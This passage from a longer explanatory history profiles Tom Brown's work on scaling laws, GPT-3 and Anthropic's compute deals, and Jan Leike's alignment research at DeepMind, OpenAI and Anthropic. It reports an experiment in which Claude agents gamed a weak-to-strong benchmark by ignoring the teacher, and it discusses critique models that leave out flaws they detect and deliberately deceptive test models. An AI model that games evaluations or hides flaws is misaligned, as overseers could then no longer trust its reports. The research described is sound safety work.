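The disagreement is about what would have happened without Anthropic. Amodei's defenders can fairly say that Google and OpenAI would have gone on building larger models, and that OpenAI would have kept the people who made GPT-3, so the frontier might not be far behind where it is. But the same reasoning weakens the claim to influence, because if Anthropic can't slow the race by leaving it, it has to show that it changes how the other companies behave. The laws it backed and OpenAI's support for a slowdown are some evidence of that, but neither has made anyone slow down yet.

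## Tom Brown, from GPT-3 to Anthropic's computing power

Tom Brown was the only co-author of the 2017 paper who founded Anthropic with Dario Amodei. He had just led the engineering of GPT-3, at the time a far larger language model than anyone else had trained. He brought mostly practical skill to Anthropic, where he is responsible for computing power, or compute.

### From start-ups to OpenAI

Brown worked in start-ups after earning a master's degree at MIT in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences. He was the first employee of Linked Language and also worked at MoPub, a mobile advertising company, according to InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, a summary of his 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. He also co-founded Grouper, which arranged drinks between two groups of three friends, and was its chief technology officer, according to The Org's *Tom Brown*.

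In September 2026, Brown explained his change of career on stage with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Friends had told him in 2014 that AI might reach human level within 50 years. IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026) reported that this sounded crazy to him, but he thought nothing more important could ever happen to humanity, so he began teaching himself AI. OpenAI was founded about a year later.

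The best evidence of what Brown did on the 2017 experiments is RL-Teacher, a public version of the method that OpenAI released that August. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes a reward model that works with any agent, an example agent, and a web page where people compare clips, all in under 1,000 lines of code excluding the agents. The announcement credits no one, but the code is in an account called "nottombrown", the name in Brown's email address on the preprint, with thanks to Christiano and Amodei for contributions, according to SourcePulse's *rl-teacher*. Brown therefore probably wrote most of the public version. He probably also built the system that the contractors used, but that is a guess.

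At Google Brain he joined Ian Goodfellow's group, which studied inputs designed to make a model go wrong. His safety research there did not need a giant model. He was first author of *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which presented a printed sticker that made an image classifier identify a banana as a toaster. In 2018 he, Christiano and others proposed a contest in which classifiers had to never confidently confuse a bird with a bicycle, whatever picture an attacker chose.

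By 2019 he was back at OpenAI. He helped Ziegler and colleagues train language models with human feedback, but from then on he mainly worked on making models bigger.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with Brown as fourth author and Amodei as last. They trained language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for a pattern in how well the models predicted the next word.

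A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text, so a lower loss means better prediction. When neither data nor training time held a model back, the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. N₀ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³, which the authors fitted to their results. Similar formulas held for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

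The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, roughly the size of GPT-2, and 1.60 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. A model with a loss of 2.30 typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%, and one with a loss of 1.60 about 20%. The probability therefore doubles when the model has about 117 times as many parameters.

That is a small improvement, and the improvement from more computing looks even smaller. Ten times as much computing reduces the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The gains were attractive because they were predictable. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could estimate what a larger model would gain before paying for it. Amodei had argued in 2017 that scale was what mattered, and now his group had a formula for its effect. Brown described the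 scaling laws as a pivotal realisation in the 2025 interview, according to another summary of it by Summify.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" made one important mistake in advising that most of any extra computing go to a larger model and relatively little to more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat GPT-3 after training on far more text. DeepMind had learned the method from print and corrected it without hiring anyone who had worked on it.

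### GPT-3

Brown was first author of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, released in May 2020 with 31 authors. The model had ten times as many parameters as any comparable earlier model, and its loss stayed close to the predicted trend.

Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a language model to do a particular task usually trained it further on thousands of examples. GPT-3 could often pick up the task from the prompt. For example, if the user writes a few English words with their French translations and then adds another English word, the model supplies the French without any change to its parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 64% with no examples in the prompt, 68% with one and 71% with several dozen.

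GPT-3's results in arithmetic were more surprising. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit additions right. The loss had fallen smoothly between the two sizes, but skill at addition had jumped, and nobody could have predicted from the scaling laws how large a model had to be to learn it. GPT-3 was still no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences.

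The GPT-3 paper is unusually clear about who did what. Brown was one of seven people who built the large models and the system for training them, and one of four who ran the main training experiments. The paper credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and Amodei with leading the research.

The engineering was difficult because the model did not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, its 175 billion parameters took up 350 gigabytes, and the Nvidia chips that OpenAI used held at most 32. The engineers had to divide the layers, and the calculations within each layer, among many chips and keep the chips synchronized. A machine doing a million billion operations a second would have needed ten years to do the computing for the training. Brown wrote on Twitter in June 2020 that the work had involved "gnarly distributed system problems", which he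 loved but called an acquired taste.

In another post he said the two hardest things about this kind of engineering are that results take minutes or days to arrive and that errors are often silent. With GPT-3, for example, a bug left some of the test questions in the training text, and by the time the team noticed, retraining was too expensive. They could only estimate how much the bug had inflated the scores. Someone who has been through such a run knows which silent errors to look for. In an August 2020 talk, Brown called the model "incredibly expensive and inconvenient", according to CEOInterviews' *Tom Brown on costs*.

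### What Brown and his colleagues took to Anthropic

Five of Anthropic's seven founders had worked on GPT-3: Brown, Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Jack Clark. Ben Mann, the GPT-3 paper's second author, went with them to Anthropic. In the 2025 interview, Brown described training infrastructure and computing power as early priorities for the new company.

Anthropic had its 52-billion-parameter model by December 2021. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers working from published papers on donated computers, released one with 20 billion two months later. We would expect such a lead if the founders brought a skill that outsiders lacked, though Anthropic also had $124 million and EleutherAI did not. Large companies did not need Brown to build even larger models. Nvidia and Microsoft announced one with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, and DeepMind announced one with 280 billion that December.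 But the founders' experience brought Anthropic close to the frontier in its first year.

They also brought a plan in which computing was the main input, so Anthropic needed to be able to use whatever chips it could get. It runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, which need different software. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company's S-1 describes a system that allocates work among these chips and took years of investment to build. This helps with costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

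Brown gives his title on X as co-founder and chief compute officer. According to *Tom Brown*, an unsourced NeuronFeed profile, he leads a team named Core Resources, which is responsible for the computers behind Claude. He shares this work with Rahul Patil. When Patil became chief technology officer, Anthropic announced that his job would include compute and infrastructure engineering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Monzo founder Tom Blomfield joins Anthropic* that the compute team hired Blomfield, a founder of the British bank Monzo, in July 2026. Brown was not on Anthropic's board in May 2026, when Palazzolo listed its directors for The Information.

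### Anthropic's computing commitments

Reporters who read the first version of the S-1 in October reached different totals, mainly because they counted different leases. Forlini calculated $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave a total of up to $750 billion, including leases on chips, and Mowshowitz gave about $800 billion. The amendment of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of that in the year from 30 September 2026, and expects to incur about half of the $900.9 billion by the end of 2030.

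The table lists the largest suppliers whose amounts are public, plus one smaller supplier. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported the minimum amounts for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Forlini reported the figures for SpaceX and for Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's project to set up its own data centres. The last row comes from an unnamed source cited in The Information's *Anthropic Strikes $13.7 Billion Compute Deal With Trump-Linked Rum Group*.

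| Supplier | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Nvidia chips, through 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Payable even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity |
| Partners in Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion before interest | Five years' rent; the partners find the sites and power and manage the buildings |
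| Rum Group | $13.7 billion | Six years |

The rows mix minimums and maximums, so they don't add up to a meaningful total. Some of the rest of Anthropic's computing power comes from smaller suppliers, such as Nscale and Lambda, and from further chip leases. Anthropic has also announced a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for several gigawatts of Google's chips from 2027, and Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing.

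So far Anthropic has been able to pay for its computing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, and 55% of it a year later. In the third quarter of 2026, however, $5 billion of short-term computing helped turn an operating profit into a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that money is unlikely to be the first thing that limits Anthropic's expansion.

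Brown's job makes him at least partly responsible for all this, but there is little public evidence that he negotiated any particular contract. The closest evidence concerns the deals with SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, draws on a Wall Street Journal profile to report that Brown has calmed Anthropic's relations with both Musk and the White House. In June 2026 Brown replaced Amodei in talks with the Trump administration about an export restriction. People involved told Wired that the talks then went better, according to Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic’s White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track*. Brown may well have helped Anthropic get Musk's computers in the same way, but Amodei was the one who publicly explained, in December 2025, how the company decides how much to buy. He said that it plans for growth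 near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected.

### Safety or scale?

Brown can point to a safety reason for working on scale. In an August 2020 talk, he called for "public goods" research into making models like GPT-3 interpretable and robust, according to CEOInterviews. GPT-3's arithmetic also supports Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need the most capable models, which requires people who know how to train them. A researcher with only the 13-billion-parameter version would have had little idea how well the full model could add, and dangerous abilities may emerge just as unevenly as models grow.

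But researchers can study a large model without working for the company that builds the next one, and Brown's safety research at Google used ordinary image classifiers. His engineering made models more capable whether or not anyone used them for safety. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. These figures don't match Zinner's 55% of revenue, so the categories probably differ, but most of the money clearly goes into developing models. None of the sources lists spending on safety research separately.

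The commitments also make restraint harder. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion over twelve months, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. If the company paused training or held back a model, it would still owe much of that money but have less revenue to pay it. These contracts would discourage Anthropic from slowing down even if its competitors stopped, though its critics usually blame competition for its reluctance to slow down alone.

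On this evidence, Brown's skill has mainly helped make AI models more capable. Nvidia, Microsoft and DeepMind would have trained very large models without him, probably within a year or two, so his effect on the field was modest. His effect on Anthropic was much larger, because without people who could train such models it would have had no frontier systems to study or sell.

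## Jan Leike moves from DeepMind to OpenAI

Jan Leike left DeepMind for OpenAI in January 2021, around the time that his three OpenAI co-authors were leaving it, and became its head of alignment. He helped lead InstructGPT, the project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, before OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023. He is best known for his work on Superalignment, OpenAI's programme for controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

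As the podcaster Daniel Filan noted in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike had spent four years at DeepMind working on human feedback and ways to extend it. He seems to have said little in public about why he left. His closest explanation is a May 2024 post on X, in which he wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do this research. He made no complaint about DeepMind in the post. In early 2021 OpenAI had GPT-3 and a team that had made human feedback work on language, but too few senior people to lead that team.

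### The plan from 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a way to extend the 2017 method to tasks that people cannot judge alone. Legg and Martic were co-authors. The 2017 method learns the goal separately from the behaviour, so researchers can inspect the goal on its own and switch to a better agent when one becomes available. Users don't need to know how to do the task, as long as they can recognise a good result.

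Often they can't. A person can't easily tell whether a page of machine code is correct, or what a new gene will eventually do to an ecosystem. The answer Leike and colleagues proposed was recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks help people to judge harder ones. One of their examples was an agent that writes fantasy novels. Training it with the 2017 method alone would be hopelessly slow, because someone would have to read a whole novel before giving a single judgment. With assistants it would go roughly like this:

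1. People train assistants on small jobs that most educated readers can check, such as summarising the plot, correcting the grammar, describing how a character develops and assessing the flow of the prose.
2. The novel-writing agent produces its books. A person judges them with the help of the assistants' reports, and a reward model learns from those judgments.
3. The agents trained in this way help people to judge something harder still, and the process repeats.

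Their other main example was an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent checks the experiments and reviews the paper for clarity and novelty. Five years later, building an agent that can do research became the central aim of Superalignment.

The plan depends on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn what users want accurately enough from data, without anyone writing it down as a formula. The other is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues pointed out that the second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but argued that it holds if the user asks for an explanation with the answer.

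They supported the second assumption with an analogy from the theory of computation. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a large network exactly once can take exponentially long with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. In logical notation, ordinary reward modelling suits problems of the form ∃x φ(x), meaning that some behaviour x passes the person's check φ. An assistant extends this to ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where x has to pass the check for every y. For example, if x is a program and y is an input to it, the agent proposes a program, the assistant searches for an input that breaks it, and the person only has to look at what happens on that input. Each further layer of assistants adds another alternation of "there is" and "for every". The analogy gives some reason for optimism about which tasks the method could handle in principle, but it assumes that the assistant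 always finds a bad input if one exists.

Leike and colleagues acknowledged that if the assistants' reports leave out some aspect of the novel, the agent may do anything with that aspect. They called loopholes in the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also didn't know whether mistakes would build up from one round to the next. If each round preserved 95% of what the user wanted and lost the rest, only about 60% would be left after ten rounds, unless later rounds corrected earlier ones. They warned readers not to treat the paper as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, and set aside the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow.

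In 2021, OpenAI needed someone to run the research after Christiano and Amodei had left. It did not need Leike to learn about recursive reward modelling. The paper was public, and it described the method as a version of iterated amplification, an idea Christiano had developed with Amodei and others.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned to predict the next word of a web page, not to do what a user asks. Given an instruction, it might continue with more instructions of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions in three stages.

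| Stage | What people supplied | Training prompts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Good answers that labellers wrote themselves | About 13,000 | A version of GPT-3 that imitates those answers |
| Reward model | Rankings of between four and nine replies to each prompt | About 33,000 | A reward model with 6 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | No new judgments | About 31,000 | InstructGPT |

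Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. Labellers had to write the first prompts, because few customers sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Nearly half the prompts in the reward-model data were requests for a piece of writing, and over 96% of the data was in English.

Ranking saves labour, since a ranking of four replies contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model learned from these comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry penalty as in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues found that it overfitted when they shuffled all the comparisons together, so they processed those from each prompt as a group. In the third stage they maximised

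r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + γ log π(z)

The first two terms are the reward and the penalty for drifting that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, except that ρ is now the model from the imitation stage. In the last term, which is new, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets how much the model gains by continuing to predict such text well. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because feedback training had made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. It removed most of this decline.

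About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, did the labelling. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. The researchers supervised them as closely as in the 2020 summarisation project. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which is close to the researchers' rate of agreement with one another in 2020, although the labellers worked on a far wider range of tasks.

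In the best-known result, labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT's answers included invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Training the largest model with reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

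The people who judged the results had also supplied the training data, so the model might have just learned their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with a separate group of labellers, who preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. They also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. The finding seems solid, but it concerns how helpful people found the answers, not how much the models knew. On a test of truthfulness, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger versions did better.

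The largest model still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. The researchers suspected that it had seen too few questions with false premises in training. It also hedged its answers to simple questions, perhaps because labellers had rewarded caution and the reward model had learned that preference. More seriously, InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. Anthropic's first assistant, which appeared a few weeks later, included training against harmful requests from the start.

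Christiano and Leike were both primary authors of the InstructGPT paper, and Leike and Ryan Lowe led the team. The paper already lists Christiano at the Alignment Research Center and Amanda Askell at Anthropic, with notes that they did the work while at OpenAI. The method came mostly from people who had been at OpenAI before Leike. Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Christiano had all worked on summarisation there, and the paper presents its procedure as a continuation of the 2019 and 2020 work. Leike's plan most clearly shaped the paper's definition of the goal, because Ouyang and colleagues took from the plan the idea that an aligned model acts as its user intends. MATS's *Jan Leike*, a short biography from a research training programme, credits him with prototyping RLHF at DeepMind and with involvement in InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the alignment of GPT-4.

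InstructGPT implements only the bottom layer of the 2018 plan, because people judged everything without assistance. Ouyang and colleagues accepted that work on current models did not directly address the problems of aligning superhuman ones, but they thought the steady feedback about what worked made up for this.

### Model-written critiques

The next step was to give the human judge an assistant. Leike told Filan that the simplest kind is a model that critiques another model's work. People are bad at finding bugs in code, for instance, but they can usually tell whether a bug described in a critique is real.

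*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes OpenAI's test of the idea. Labellers looked for flaws in answers, some with the help of a model's critiques. Those with help found more flaws of every kind and severity, and rated the answers lower. Most of the critiques they wrote drew on one from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those further. They took slightly longer because they had more to write. The gains were largest for minor flaws and omissions, and smaller for major flaws and factual errors. The critique model had learned from the same pool of labellers, so it may mainly have made them as careful as they already were at their best. It had not yet helped anyone judge work beyond their own ability.

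An assistant could also detect a flaw and fail to mention it. Leike explained to Filan how his team hoped to measure this. They take an answer, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and train a model to tell the two apart. Then they ask the model for a critique and check whether it mentions the flaw. Suppose the model picks out the flawed version 90% of the time but mentions the flaw in only 60% of its critiques. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap, and it suggests that the model can detect flaws that its critiques leave out. The measure works even when nobody knows the perfect answer, because the researchers know which version has the added flaw.

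Filan objected that training might produce critiques that only sound good to people, who would then use them to train the next critic, so that everyone got better at spotting apparent problems rather than real ones. The judges of the robot hand in 2017 had made much the same mistake. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out. He proposed deliberately training a deceptive model and testing whether assisted judges could catch it. He also mentioned a preliminary experiment in which people who could not program used an assistant to look for faults in code and didn't know what to ask it. If that result holds more widely, assistance can extend a judge's ability but can't replace it, which limits how much each step of the plan can achieve.

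### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Leike told Rob Wiblin in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody knew how much time there was, and that four years was an ambitious deadline the team thought it could meet.

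The team wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as the best human researchers, run many copies of it, and have those copies, rather than the team itself, work out how to align their successors, including a superintelligence. Leike wanted AI to do at least 99% of the tasks so that the same number of people could do about 100 times as much research.

OpenAI divided the work into three parts. The team would first develop training methods, using AI to help people judge difficult work and studying how models behave on tasks that nobody can supervise. It would then check the trained model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and signs of problems inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. Leike stressed to Wiblin that the checks had to stay separate from the training, because a model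 trained to pass a test may learn only how to pass it.

An obvious objection is that the plan is circular, because an AI system that can do alignment research may already be dangerous, and making it trustworthy is itself the alignment problem. Leike answered that a human-level AI researcher is much easier to align than a superintelligence. Its users could give it small, separate tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment, none of which would require it to pursue long-term goals of its own. It could also be less capable than an AI system trained without such precautions, because it would not have to compete for customers.

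This is a reasonable answer as long as people can follow what the system is doing. Leike also addressed a second worry, that the same system could speed up the race to build more powerful AI, but his answer is weaker. He argued that alignment would benefit more because fewer people work on it. That is true if AI adds the same amount of labour to both fields. If it makes every researcher ten times as productive, the larger field keeps the same proportional lead, and a company can still give the extra labour to whichever field it prefers.

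Superalignment is the best evidence that Leike brought a research plan to OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement prioritized using AI to help people judge other AI systems, and its automated researcher closely resembles the 2018 paper's example of an agent that writes research papers. OpenAI also put Leike, who co-wrote that paper, in charge and let him recruit a team, which publishing the paper could not have achieved by itself.

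### Weak teachers and strong students

In the 2018 plan, assistants were meant to improve people's judgment. The team's best-known experiment, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens if that judgment stays poor. Leike and Sutskever were co-authors. Since no superhuman model was available, the researchers used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

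They first trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained a large model on the correct answers, which showed what it could do with perfect supervision. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the small teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%, and the large student trained on the teacher's labels gets 70%, then the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the teacher and the large model, and the PGR is 0.5. If the student only copied its teacher, it would also get 60%, and the PGR would be 0.

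There is a reason to hope for more than 0. A large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so the teacher may only need to indicate which task it wants done. The students did nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts on the three kinds of task:

- On 22 standard language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median was about 25%.
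- On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was not much smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers.
- In predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and hardly ever more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues then tried some simple improvements. For the language tests, they added a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher's label contradicted it. This raised the 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, they had the small model teach a slightly larger one, which then taught a larger one. This worked better than a single big step, much as Leike and Christiano had hoped in their earlier plans. But this method helped only a little on the language tests and not at all with predicting preferences.

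The poor result on preferences matters most here, because predicting them is what a reward model does. Further training on the text of the replies, without the human choices, raised the figure by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best combination reached 30% to 40%, but it relied partly on stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers could identify only by looking at the correct answers. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without new methods. They did not train an agent against these reward models, which would have given it a chance to exploit their errors.

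"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why its experiment may be too optimistic. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied those of a smaller model. Also, the models' original training data probably included human discussions of many of the test questions, but no such text will exist for questions that only a superhuman model can answer.

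### What has become of the methods

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, and Leike continued the research at Anthropic. Other researchers took up the question of when a student model can surpass its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on the student's errors, which show that the student can do well only if the teacher is fairly accurate and its confidence matches its accuracy. Too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student copy the teacher's mistakes, as Burns and colleagues had seen in practice.

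Assisted judgment has made less progress on the tasks it was meant for. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that his team had spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and hadn't made much progress. He didn't really know why, but his best guess was that careful reasoning doesn't help with the examples they had labels for. AI does now help to judge AI in a more routine way at Anthropic, where one model tries to provoke another into bad behaviour and a third rates the result. Leike called this the best available measure of alignment, though very imperfect. He also described current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce.

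Leike was much more optimistic about the automated researcher, which he thought was "in sight". Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported an experiment that joined the two halves of the Superalignment programme. Leike was again an author, as was Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the 2023 experiment. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of improving weak-to-strong training and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings.

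The test was again to predict which replies people prefer, this time with two small public models. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods, which scored 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and combines this with the larger model's own predictions to produce better labels. It trains the larger model on those labels, then repeats the process with the improved model.

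The figure of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could make unlimited attempts and see the score after each one. They also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher altogether. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. But the best method also worked on tasks the agents had not used to develop it, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), so the improvement was real, at least for small models. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

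Later in 2026, Anthropic had Claude train other models to do better on public tests for common failures such as deception and flattery. A computer can score the results of these projects, which is not true of most alignment research. Leike argues that researchers can turn more of their problems into ones a computer can score, and that models can make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas. One reader commented under *Alignment is not solved* that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. This is a harder version of the question Leike and colleagues left open in 2018, because errors that every assistant shares could go unnoticed in each round of checking.

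## Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI and joins Anthropic

The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Hetzner reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (2024) that both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, had resigned from OpenAI within hours of each other by the morning of 15 May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work in the company. Leike announced on 28 May that he was joining Anthropic.

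### Leike's reasons and OpenAI's reply

Leike explained his resignation on X on Friday 17 May, the day after his last day at work. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached "a breaking point", according to Editor & Publisher. His best-known line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn (2024) drew on for their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He also complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, that it was sometimes short of computing power, and that its research was getting harder to do.

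Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied on X that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". As Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), they put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make more powerful future models safe. They did not answer the complaint about computing power.

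Leike disagreed with Altman and Brockman over how many resources OpenAI should already be devoting to models that nobody had built yet. He did not object to testing, and he had helped lead InstructGPT, which relied on the kind of feedback from current models that Altman and Brockman wanted. Superalignment was not mainly theoretical either, since its best-known result came from experiments with GPT-4.

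### The pledge of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later in the same announcement, it described the pledge differently, spreading the 20% over four years and giving the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

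In both versions, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of whatever it acquired later. The promised share of its total computing power would therefore shrink as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units, used 100 in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, it would use 1,500 units over four years, and the promised 20 would be 1.3% of them. Leike was still pleased with the promise and wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

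OpenAI never gave the team a timetable. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. But all six of his sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra chips between budgets, OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

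Five of the six sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. The sixth source said the problem had existed from the start. By either account, Leike had a research plan and a team but could not get the chips OpenAI had publicly promised.

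All six spoke anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs, and some feared losing their shares because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing the agreements. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

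That summer, five US senators asked in a letter whether OpenAI would honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to NDTV. Altman wrote in a post on 1 August that the commitment covered "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced in Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*).

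Altman's version differs from the 2023 pledge. The original allowed for other teams, but only if they worked on superintelligence. OpenAI had described its safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as additional to the new effort, whereas Altman's phrase "safety efforts across the entire company" would include it. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", and the omission made the commitment sound larger.

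On any ordinary reading, Leike's complaint was justified, because OpenAI used the promise of 20% to recruit researchers to a particular team, then refused that team's requests and closed it with more than three of the four years left. OpenAI may not have broken the literal promise, since the four years run until July 2027 and it could in principle provide most of the computing power near the end. An outsider can't check without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 and what it counts towards the total.

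### Where the team went

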